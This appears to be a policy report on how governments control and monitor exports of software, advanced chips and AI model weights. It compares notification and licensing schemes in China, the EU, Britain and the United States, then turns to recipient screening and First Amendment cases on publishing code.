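The comment period closed on 15 November 2026. The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. If they have not, the registration duty still applies and the licence rules are still a proposal.

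Earlier revisions took much longer than a few weeks. The ministries published a draft at the end of 2022 and the final catalogue on 21 December 2023. 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024) report in *因时而变*, another Han Kun note, that the final version cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134, and officials narrowed or clarified some of the draft's new entries on advanced technologies after hearing from industry. The next revision was published as a draft in January 2025 and as a final list in July. The thresholds for AI models could therefore still change, although officials had already consulted leading companies before October and adjusted some of the AI entries.

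Companies may get little warning when the catalogue changes. The 2023 and 2025 catalogues both took effect on the day they were published, according to IP March's *China Revised Catalogue Of Technologies Prohibited Or Restricted From Export Again* (2025). If the ministries do the same again, Baidu could need a licence to finish delivery the day after it registers its Riyadh contract.

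## What must exporters report, and can a government still refuse?

Reporting schemes differ in what the government learns and whether it learns in time to act. A company that registers an AI export in China names the buyer in advance, but it can apparently send the files the same day. An American company that sells encrypted database software may not have to report the product for thirteen months, and it never names the buyers. Some schemes make exporters wait for an answer, some add audits, and some require developers to report on a model while they are still training it.

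### General authorisations in the European Union

Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) controls electronic transfers of listed software and technology as well as shipments of goods. To limit paperwork, it also calls for general licences or similar relief for some transfers, such as those to a cloud. Any exporter that meets the published conditions can use a Union general export authorisation, and national authorities supervise its use. The EU takes most of its control list from international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had not listed general-purpose AI models as of 2025. A European developer would therefore need permission mainly for a model covered by an existing entry, such as the one for intrusion software.

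Two of the eight authorisations matter most for software. EU007 covers transfers within a corporate group to 16 countries, including India, Singapore and Brazil but not China. For example, a French security company might use it to have its subsidiary in Bangalore help develop its encryption software. According to *Union General Export Authorisation guidance*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, the exporter must wholly own the recipient, or the two must be sister companies. The parent company must be in the EU or a close partner such as the United States or Japan, and must guarantee compliance. The exporter also needs an internal compliance programme, and must register with the national authority and give notice at least 30 days before the first transfer.

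After that, the company's engineers can send files to its Bangalore subsidiary every day, and the company reports once a year on its use of the EU007 authorisation. If it sold a tenth of the subsidiary to an Indian investor, it could no longer use EU007. The authorisation excludes intrusion software and equipment for intercepting communications, which the American encryption rules also treat more strictly.

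EU008 covers sales of encryption products to outside customers. The product must use published or commercially approved standards, and the customer must not be able to change its encryption. EU008 does not cover exports to about 40 countries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. An exporter must register before using the authorisation, supply technical data if officials ask, and report at least once a year on quantities, values and intended end users. The American annual report on similar products does not require any of those three details.

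Authorities can still refuse. They can tell an exporter that a particular sale may serve a weapons programme or human rights abuses, which takes that sale outside the authorisation. They can also bar a company from using EU008 on national security grounds. But they can only stop a sale they know about. An exporter of goods cites the authorisation on its customs declaration. Downloads involve no such declaration, so officials may first see a software customer's name in an annual report, long after the customer has installed the product.

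European exporters use general authorisations far more often than individual licences. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 133,470 authorisations and notifications in 2024. EU general authorisations account for 89,388 of them, national ones for 23,406 and individual licences for 18,549. The count is incomplete because member states supply the data on general authorisations voluntarily. Governments refused 487 exports that year.

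EU general authorisations covered about €9 billion of the €77.6 billion in authorised trade. Of that, €8.6 billion went through EU001, which covers most listed items going to close partners, leaving about €0.4 billion for the other seven, including EU007 and EU008. Trade value is a poor measure of EU007's use, though, since a company may send its subsidiary valuable source code without charging for it. The largest share by value, 47 per cent, went through global authorisations, which let one named exporter send a type of item to several users or countries. The Commission can't break that trade down precisely by item or destination because national practices differ, so even a licensing system can leave officials with only a rough picture of what they have allowed.

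### British open licences and their audits

Britain has a similar system of open general export licences, including some for encryption products and dual-use technology. A company registers online with the Export Control Joint Unit, the government's licensing office, and can then export within the licence's terms without asking again. It also files a yearly return for most of these licences.

The office also audits the companies that use these licences. An inspector usually visits within months of a company's first export and returns at intervals that depend on the risk. The inspector checks the records for a sample of exports to see whether the licence covered the item and the destination, and whether the company had collected the required documents from the customer. For software, the records include emails and download logs. If the company has made mistakes, the office can write to its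 directors, visit again or suspend its use of the licence. It can also refer the case to the customs authority, HMRC, which can offer a financial settlement instead of prosecution.

An audit can find a misclassified product, but it can't undo past exports. A yearly return seldom reveals a misclassification, because the company that made the mistake also fills in the form. A company that wrongly decided it needed no licence at all might never register, in which case it would neither file a return nor be audited.

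### Notify and wait

The United States has stricter notification rules for some computer chips. In October 2023 BIS created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which took effect that November. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023) describes the products as "gray-zone" chips that fall just below the main control limits. The exception covers sales to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed destinations, and to companies headquartered there.

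The exporter files a notice at least 25 days before the first shipment, through the same electronic system used for licence applications. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to state the chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which relates that performance to the chip's size. The exporter must also attach a data sheet showing whether the chip is meant for data centres, and identify the buyer, quantity and value. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same user, up to the stated totals, which the exporter can base on a sales forecast. Each shipment still needs a written purchase order.

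BIS can tell the exporter during the wait that it needs a licence. Otherwise, on the twenty-fifth day, the agency's tracking system issues either a confirmation number or a notice to apply for a licence. The exporter needs the number for its export filing, so it cannot go ahead just because BIS has not replied, as exporters of encryption products can after their 30-day wait. The waiting period pauses during a lapse in government funding, so the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025 could have more than doubled the wait.

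BIS therefore learns who will receive what, in time to refuse the export. For a chip exporter, this differs from licensing mainly in its speed and fixed deadline. BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* also allows only one end user per notice and excludes distributors. If a notice names more than one end user, BIS returns it without considering it.

Licence exception NAC appears to have survived the November 2026 chip rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), names two licence exceptions that the rule eliminated, and NAC is not one of them. The rule also added monthly reports for some chips sent to American-owned companies.

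A similar notice would suit a developer that wanted to send model weights to one company abroad, but not API access, since a service with a million foreign customers would have to file a million notices. Like China's registration form, the notice would also fit an open-weight release poorly.

### Reporting during development

By the time a developer is ready to export a model, it has already finished training and may be under pressure to release the model. In September 2024 BIS proposed to collect information earlier. Its rule would have applied to American companies, and to anyone in the United States, that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. A cluster would have counted if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training and its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits a second. Running at full speed, a cluster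 at that limit would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

Every quarter, a company would have told BIS whether it had done either of these things or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
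- who owned and held the weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which evaluators try to make a model do harmful things;
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter for defence, and on an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

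Under the proposal, officials would have learned about a model months before its release, whether or not anyone meant to export it. The proposal would not have given them power to stop the training or the release, and they would not have received a list of customers. But BIS could have used the answers to decide which companies to send an is-informed letter. One weakness was that reports were due quarterly, so a company that decided in early January to start training in February might not have had to report until April.

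Other governments already require reports at this stage. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists the EU's incident reports for the most capable models, a California safety law in force since January 2026, and China's security assessment, which more than 700 large models had completed by the end of 2025. The Chinese assessment applies to services for the public in China, as Hogue-Spears explains in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. A model that a Chinese company sold only abroad could therefore avoid the assessment but still need an export registration.

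### The voluntary review of June 2026

President Trump brought back early review in a voluntary form with his executive order of 2 June 2026. He told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a framework for developers of the most advanced models. Officials would build a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models it covered. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies.

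If it does, the developer can give federal agencies confidential access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after the president worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, a LessWrong commentary, says the cut to 30 days was probably right because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

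Just Security points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not to the public, and that the order doesn't settle what happens afterwards. The government's access might end, the developer might agree to extend it, or the two might limit the model to the trusted partners indefinitely.

Formally, the government can't refuse anything. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) quotes the clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". It adds that a mandatory system would first need a government test able to detect dangerous abilities. OpenAI agreed within days to take part. Lawfare observes that the framework's terms did not exist yet, which gave companies that joined early a chance to influence them.

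GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request, provides the best evidence of how voluntary the review is. Hogue-Spears dates its broad release to 9 July, after more testing. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, nevertheless calls the result "de facto licensing", because the government had just shown with Anthropic that it could use export controls against a model. That description fits developers' incentives well but the law less well, since a developer could decline the review without breaking any rule, and officials would still have to find legal grounds to stop a release.

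The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. According to the Center for American Progress, it covers general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found in mid-October that outsiders still could not tell which models qualified, or whether a developer in the framework could also share its model with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters for export control because an allied government that wanted to test an American model might have to rely on Washington's findings.

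| Scheme | What officials learn | When they learn it | Whether they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU007 | The exporter's plan to use it, then its yearly use | 30 days before first use, then yearly | By barring the exporter from using it |
| EU008 | Quantities, values and intended users | After the sales, at least yearly | Yes, if they learn of a sale some other way |
| British open licence | Yearly use; contracts and transfer logs at an audit | Mostly afterwards | By suspending later use |
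| NAC | The chip, buyer, quantity and value | 25 days before the first shipment | Yes, by requiring a licence |
| 2024 BIS proposal | Training plans, security and test results | Often before training | No |
| June 2026 review | What the model can do, from direct access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Not under the order |

### How officials can check a report

Most of these schemes rely on the exporter's own records. American exporters must keep theirs for five years, and European exporters for five years from the end of the year of export. For a model, useful records would include a log of every transfer and a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. An inspector could use the hash to confirm that a customer's file is the one the exporter reported, but not to find out whether the customer had made another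 copy.

Public figures on enforcement are limited, and they don't show how often exporters break the rules. The European Commission counted 270 infringements of the dual-use rules in 2024, up from 192 in 2023, while the number of penalties rose from 122 to 144. The number of staff working on the rules barely changed. Infringements may have risen because companies broke the rules more often or because authorities got better at finding and recording violations.

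Outside testing reduces reliance on the exporter. In the June 2026 review, officials can test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's account of its tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* describes two bills in Congress that would go further. One would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the other would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents that companies report.

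Employees may know things that auditors and testers would miss, such as an unreported copy of the weights or a test result that managers left out. California's law protects some safety staff at large AI developers if they report catastrophic risks. When penalties for sanctions violations exceed $1 million, the US Treasury can pay people who reported the violations 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties. In 2023 BIS encouraged people to report export violations through that programme. A foreign employee may still hesitate to report an employer that sponsors her visa.

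Governments also reward companies that report their own violations. A company can send BIS a short first notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. Under the penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, disclosure roughly halves the base penalty, which is the starting point for a fine. Suppose a company exported software worth $2 million without a required licence. In an ordinary case, the base penalty would be up to $2 million, or up to $1 million if the company had disclosed the violation. In an egregious case, it would be up to $4 million, or up to $2 million with disclosure. BIS then adjusts the amount for other factors, and deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against the company.

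Two software cases show how much outcomes can differ. The German company SAP disclosed that it and its partners had sent software and updates to users in Iran more than 20,000 times. In 2021 it paid just over $8 million, avoided prosecution and agreed to give BIS audit reports for three years. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, got no credit for voluntary disclosure over its sales to a Chinese military university. In 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Disclosure explains only part of the gap, because Cadence's customer was on the Entity List and some Cadence employees had hidden its identity.

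These guidelines are hard to apply to model weights. When a company gives a partner a copy of the weights for free, there is no invoice to base the fine on. BIS can use the market value or the benefit to the exporter instead, but an unreleased model has no market price. If officials chose a low value, the maximum fine would be the fixed sum of about $375,000 per violation, far less than a frontier model costs to train. Criminal penalties and the loss of export privileges would matter much more to a company that trains such models.

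### What a technical report on a model should contain

A useful report would need to cover at least the training compute, the evaluation results, the security of the weights and the recipients. The first two describe the model and rarely change between exports, but the recipients change with every deal. For sensitive products, the encryption rules already require one technical filing per product and separate, regular sales reports. A developer could likewise file one technical report for each model, update it after significant further training, and send a short notice for each new recipient of the weights.

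| Item | What the developer would report | How officials could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Active parameters, tokens, later training and data from other models | Repeat the calculation; compare it with chip logs and cloud bills | Training at an undisclosed site; another company's compute behind distilled data |
| Evaluation results | The exact version, tasks, tools, number of attempts and state of the safeguards | Repeat the tests, or run secret ones | Abilities that neither side managed to draw out |
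| Security of the weights | Where copies are, who can reach them, and how fast data can leave | Inspect the site; hire people to try to break in | A copy that someone has already taken |
| Recipients | Legal names, owners, locations, purpose and right to pass on the files | Compare contracts and transfer logs with the recipient's own records | Hidden owners; later copying |

Training compute is the easiest item to verify, because the developer's suppliers also keep records. The earlier model with 500 billion active parameters needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose its developer used 50,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept them at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the training in 6 million seconds, or about 69 days. If the developer reported only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the same chips should have finished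 in about 17 days. Officials who saw a cloud bill for 69 days could ask the developer to explain the difference, though the bill would not prove the report false, since the company might have run failed experiments or other models.

Officials can repeat an evaluation only if they have the same model. A score reported without the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards is almost useless for repeating the evaluation. Where the tests must stay secret, Tech Policy Press suggests publishing a simpler compute or capability screen, so that developers at least know whether officials will review them.

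The security section also creates a risk, because a government file describing how every leading developer protects its weights would be very valuable to a thief. It would be safer if inspectors examined the details on site and the report listed only the locations, the standard the developer claims to meet and the date of the last outside test.

A developer that sends weights to a few companies can easily report who received them. With an API, the developer knows who pays for each account but may not know who uses it, and a reseller can hide many users behind one account. After an open-weight release, the developer can report only when and where it published the files.

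## How do the rules restrict who may receive a model?

The United States removed model weights from its control list in November 2026. Since then, whether an American developer needs a licence to send a model abroad has depended mainly on the recipient. Governments bar recipients by country, name, ownership or headquarters, and intended use.

| Test | What the exporter must find out | How a recipient can get round it |
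|---|---|---|
| Country | Where the recipient is or, for a deemed export, the person's citizenship or permanent residency | Someone in an allowed country passes the item on |
| Named entity | Whether the recipient is on a government list | It sets up a company with a new name |
| Ownership or headquarters | Who owns the recipient, through every layer of holding companies, and where the ultimate parent is based | It hides its owners or moves its headquarters |
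| Intended use | What the recipient will do with the item, judging by its answers and any warning signs | It lies, or changes its plans later |

An exporter can check a country or a name in minutes, and the US government offers a free tool for searching its lists. Checking ownership or intended use can require an investigation.

Self-reporting regimes need these tests too, so that exporters can determine when they must apply for a licence. The maker of a paid messaging app can classify it and export it the same day, but still needs a licence to supply a company on the Entity List. The EU's general authorisation for encryption products likewise excludes some countries. By contrast, China's temporary registration duty for AI technology does not exclude any buyer.

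### Hacking tools and the 2015 proposal

Hacking tools are the closest software precedent, because attackers and defenders use the same ones and the harm depends largely on who has them. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a device's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The controls covered tools that generate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it.

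BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to send these items to any country except Canada. Almost the only other exception was for exports to or for the US government. Officials would have favoured applications to supply most subsidiaries of American companies, business partners in allied countries, and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have presumed denial for tools that could hide an intruder's presence or exploit flaws unknown to a product's maker. BIS could also have demanded the relevant source code.

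Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, warned that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers work in many countries and the rule could have covered their emails, bug-tracking entries and even some conversations. They argued that nobody should need a licence to report a bug so that the manufacturer can fix it. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording overbroad and vague, and found that BIS's published answers to questions had not fixed it. The civil-liberties group EFF pointed out that Britain had implemented the same agreement without trying to control intrusion software itself or affecting vulnerability reports.

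The critics had an interest in looser rules, but the government accepted much of their case. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), BIS received almost 300 comments, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar to change the text. In December 2017, Wassenaar members narrowed the tool entries to focus on "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

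BIS adopted the revised controls in October 2021, and they took effect in January 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows exports to most destinations. ACE lets the company judge the recipient itself and apply for a license only if the recipient fails one of the tests, whereas the 2015 proposal would have had an official judge each recipient after the company applied.

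### One sale and one vulnerability report

Suppose an American company sells a tool that security teams use to attack their own networks and control the attack code. The buyer is a telephone operator in Riyadh. Many such tools contain encryption and fall under the encryption rules instead, but this one doesn't. Once the company has checked the Entity List, it applies the tests in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*:

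- **Country.** ACE excludes a few heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Saudi Arabia is not among them.
- **Government user.** ACE excludes most government users in countries on any of five American lists of concern, and Saudi Arabia is on at least one. A telephone operator counts as a government user if a government holds 25 per cent of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board.
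- **Private user.** ACE also excludes many private users in countries on two of those lists, which include China and Russia but not Saudi Arabia.
- **Intended use.** The company can't use ACE if it has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

The company needs a licence if the Saudi state holds 30 per cent of the operator. If the state holds 20 per cent and doesn't control the board, the company can send the tool immediately without having to tell BIS. Selling to a bank in Riyadh would be easier, because ACE gives banks, insurers and hospitals favourable treatment and excludes them from its definition of a government user, apparently even when the state owns them.

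Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in Shenzhen. She sends the company a description of the flaw, working exploit code, an explanation of how to develop such code, and a tool that delivers the exploit. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) says that neither the flaw nor the exploit code is a controlled cybersecurity item. The explanation isn't controlled either, because she is sharing it with the manufacturer to get the flaw fixed. The delivery tool is controlled, but the ACE exemption allows her to send it to a private company for this purpose. She therefore needs no licence unless the manufacturer is on the Entity List, whose restrictions ACE doesn't override.

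If she sent the same package to a Chinese government agency that coordinates repairs, she would need a licence for the tool but not for the explanation. The agency may learn of the flaw anyway, because Chinese law requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. A manufacturer that can receive the tool without an American licence can therefore be legally required to report the flaw to a government body that would need one.

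Whether ACE applies can even depend on who attends a training session. The FAQs describe an American who trains a corporate partner's defenders in a country of concern. ACE covers the training until officials of that country's government, or their consultants, join the session.

These controls probably don't cover an ordinary AI model, because they apply to software "specially designed or modified" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. A developer that fine-tuned a model to write exploits and sent the weights abroad would have much more reason to ask BIS whether they apply. If it kept the weights on an American server, it could cite the FAQs, which state that running penetration-testing software from such a server is not an export.

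### Who owns the customer?

BIS traditionally applied Entity List restrictions to a listed company's branches but not to its "legally distinct" affiliates, according to DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025). For example, BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur Group in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025, so for two years the Entity List alone did not stop exporters from supplying those subsidiaries.

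The affiliates rule of 30 September 2025 was meant to close this gap. Under BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, the restrictions apply automatically to any company at least 50 per cent owned by one or more listed entities. The rule also covers companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List and some Treasury sanctions lists, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*.

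The rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so it covers a buyer that is 30 per cent owned by one listed company and 20 per cent owned by another. It also covers a buyer if a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, even though the listed company's indirect share is only 25 per cent. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2025) notes that the strictest Entity List requirements apply when the exporter can't determine the percentages. An exporter can therefore lose a sale if the buyer won't disclose its owners.

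The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. It gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. Until the suspension ends, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiary is not automatically restricted. Exporters can't be sure whether they will have to trace ownership from January 2027.

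### A licence for one recipient and a report for another

The chip rule of 19 November 2026 combines tests of country, headquarters and intended use. Before it, American export controls let foreign data centres rent computing power to customers who would have needed a licence to buy the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. The rule requires a licence for such rentals if the customer is a company from China or another arms-embargoed country and the computing power exceeds a limit.

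The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to a single data centre or to a linked group that operates as one. Nvidia's H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, they would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only about four months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit therefore does far more to prevent frontier training than the training of smaller capable models. A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres.

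A data centre that starts serving such customers above the limit after the sale needs a licence itself, and those that already did so before the rule have 90 days to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. A Chinese video company could rent thousands of chips in Japan to choose what its users see next, but would need a licensed data centre to train a language model on them, so the operator has to know which of the two its customer is doing.

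BIS also requires a licence to send the chips to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the exporter reports the transaction. For example, an exporter must wait for a licence before shipping servers with these chips to a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, but can ship identical servers to an American cloud company's data centre there without a licence if it reports the transaction.

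BIS presumably trusts American owners more because it can investigate and punish them more easily. Ownership doesn't show who rents the servers, though, so the exporter still needs a licence if it knows that the American-owned data centre will serve Chinese companies above the limit. BIS also threatens import restrictions and stricter controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to check recipients too.

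### Weights trained on licensed chips

The United States has also used chip licences to restrict who may receive a model trained abroad. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and similar chips to China. To qualify, the exporter must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose headquarters or parent company is there.

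If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence, or without BIS's authorisation. The buyer and its customers also may not give military users or companies on the Entity List remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS claimed authority over foreign model weights by treating them as the product of American technology. The H200 conditions achieve part of the same result through promises attached to a licence, so BIS doesn't need to list weights as a controlled item.

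The conditions could matter most for open-weight models. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of its Qwen models. If it trained a model on licensed H200s and published the weights, they would reach many undisclosed users. Read literally, the condition would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before publishing, but the rule doesn't mention open release and BIS may interpret it differently. The condition would not apply to a laboratory that bought the chips only for its own use.

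The promise would be hard to enforce. A file of weights doesn't show which chips produced it, so a company that owned both H200s and Chinese chips could claim it had used the Chinese ones to train a model. The American exporter makes the certification but doesn't control the buyer's files. If BIS discovered a breach, it could refuse later licences, but it couldn't recover the weights.

### What an exporter can find out

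Shell companies are the simplest way round a list of names, because a company formed last month won't be on any list. An ownership test catches a shell company only if the records show its real owners. A company on the list can avoid the test by using a nominee or keeping its stake at 49 per cent. Exporters can look for warning signs, such as a new company with no website ordering an expensive product, but a careful buyer will avoid showing them.

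A reseller stands between the exporter and the user. A developer can require a reseller to name its customers and allow audits, but it can't detect every copy of a file that the reseller makes. BIS's notification scheme for less powerful chips avoids this problem by excluding distributors. With cloud services, a chip exporter applying the November rule may need to know about the data centre, the company renting its servers, that company's customers and their parent companies. The exporter has a contract only with the data centre, so it must rely on what the data centre tells it about the others.

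With an API, the developer deals with users directly but in much larger numbers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies more than half owned by firms from China and other unsupported regions. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese laboratories had nevertheless used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models. OpenAI requires identity documents from some API customers before they can use certain advanced models. This check ties an account to one person but doesn't show who employs that person or who else uses the account.

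Large-scale screening also produces many false alarms. Suppose an API has a million foreign customers, of whom 1,000 are barred, and a check catches 95 per cent of the barred customers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The check would flag 950 barred customers and 9,990 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. The developer could investigate them all, which is expensive, or block them all and lose legitimate business. It would make fewer mistakes if it checked only customers who wanted the most dangerous capabilities, because it could examine each customer in this smaller group properly.

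Small exporters have the most trouble with tests that require investigation. A large chip company can pay for that work, but a five-person security firm may not be able to afford an ownership database, let alone a lawyer. Official estimates are little help in measuring this burden. BIS expected the H200 rule to add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. That is about 17 minutes per application, which can't include much time for finding out who a Chinese data centre's remote users are.

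Unclear rules add to the burden of compliance. Martin and Willis acknowledged that Google had a team of lawyers, but still asked BIS for a simple flowchart. Great Scott Gadgets, a small maker of open-source hardware, named clarity as its greatest concern in its *Wassenaar Comments* (2015). ACE is much more permissive than the proposal they were criticising, yet BIS's guidance on it covers 34 questions. A small firm that can't tell whether a customer is a government user may refuse every customer in that country, including the hospitals and banks that ACE was meant to let it serve.

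## Does free speech law allow a licence requirement for publishing model weights?

The United States has never required a licence to publish model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule covered only unpublished weights, and the export regulations still exclude most published software and technology. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, that exclusion stems from First Amendment values of free access to information, as does an exception for informational materials in American sanctions law.

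If BIS removed the exclusion for capable models, the California developer would need permission before posting its smaller model. It could sue under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, but it would have to show that publishing weights is speech. If it is, whether the rule requires a licence or a report matters a great deal.

A rule that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. They accept penalties after publication more readily, because the public can then see what the government is punishing. A licence requirement is a prior restraint, but a duty to report usually isn't, since the speaker can publish without waiting for an answer. The presumption is strong but not absolute. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*,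 from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

Licensing can be harder to defend than a ban. In a 1988 case about newspaper boxes on city pavements, the Supreme Court held that a government may not require a permit for speech if officials can refuse it at will, even if the government could lawfully ban that manner of speaking for everyone. A ban on publishing weights would have to pass other tests, but it would leave officials no room to favour one developer over another.

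### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and later wrote instructions in English. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. It replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995. That June the department said he could publish the paper without a licence, but not the code or the instructions.

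In 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein that source code is speech, and later that year that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. After President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, she held in 1997 that that department's rules were invalid too. Her order against enforcing them never took effect because it was on hold during the appeal.

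On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that source code is meant for people to read as well as for computers to run, and that cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. She did not extend the ruling to object code. The rules covered only exports, but this made no difference because Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake and the rules treated posting code online as an export.

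Fletcher then criticised the licensing process. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which she considered little better than no standard. They had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a final refusal. Because officials had such wide discretion, Bernstein could challenge the whole scheme without first applying for a licence. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption source code is mainly a tool for controlling computers.

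Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the ruling on 30 September, less than five months after it was issued, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel without rehearing it.

Bernstein also challenged the relaxed rules. According to his press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (cr.yp.to, 2003), a Justice Department lawyer told Patel in October 2002 that the government would not enforce several parts of them. Patel dismissed the case a year later. McCullagh (2003), who covered it for the news site CNET, reported a dismissal that followed the government's assurances, though some later accounts call it a settlement.

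### Junger v. Daley and what remains as precedent

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but needed a licence for the electronic version. He sued and lost in the district court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

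The Sixth Circuit did not strike down the licence requirement. It sent the case back to the district court because the rules had since changed, and told that court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which upholds a restriction if it serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than that aim requires. The Sixth Circuit also said that judges should consider what the code can do.

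| Decision | What the court held | Its force today |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, district court, 1996–97 | Source code is speech, and the licensing rules were a prior restraint | Other judges may follow it but need not |
| *Bernstein*, appeal, 1999 | The rules on source code were a prior restraint without adequate safeguards | None as precedent, because the court withdrew it |
| *Junger*, appeal, 2000 | Source code is protected, under intermediate scrutiny | Binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

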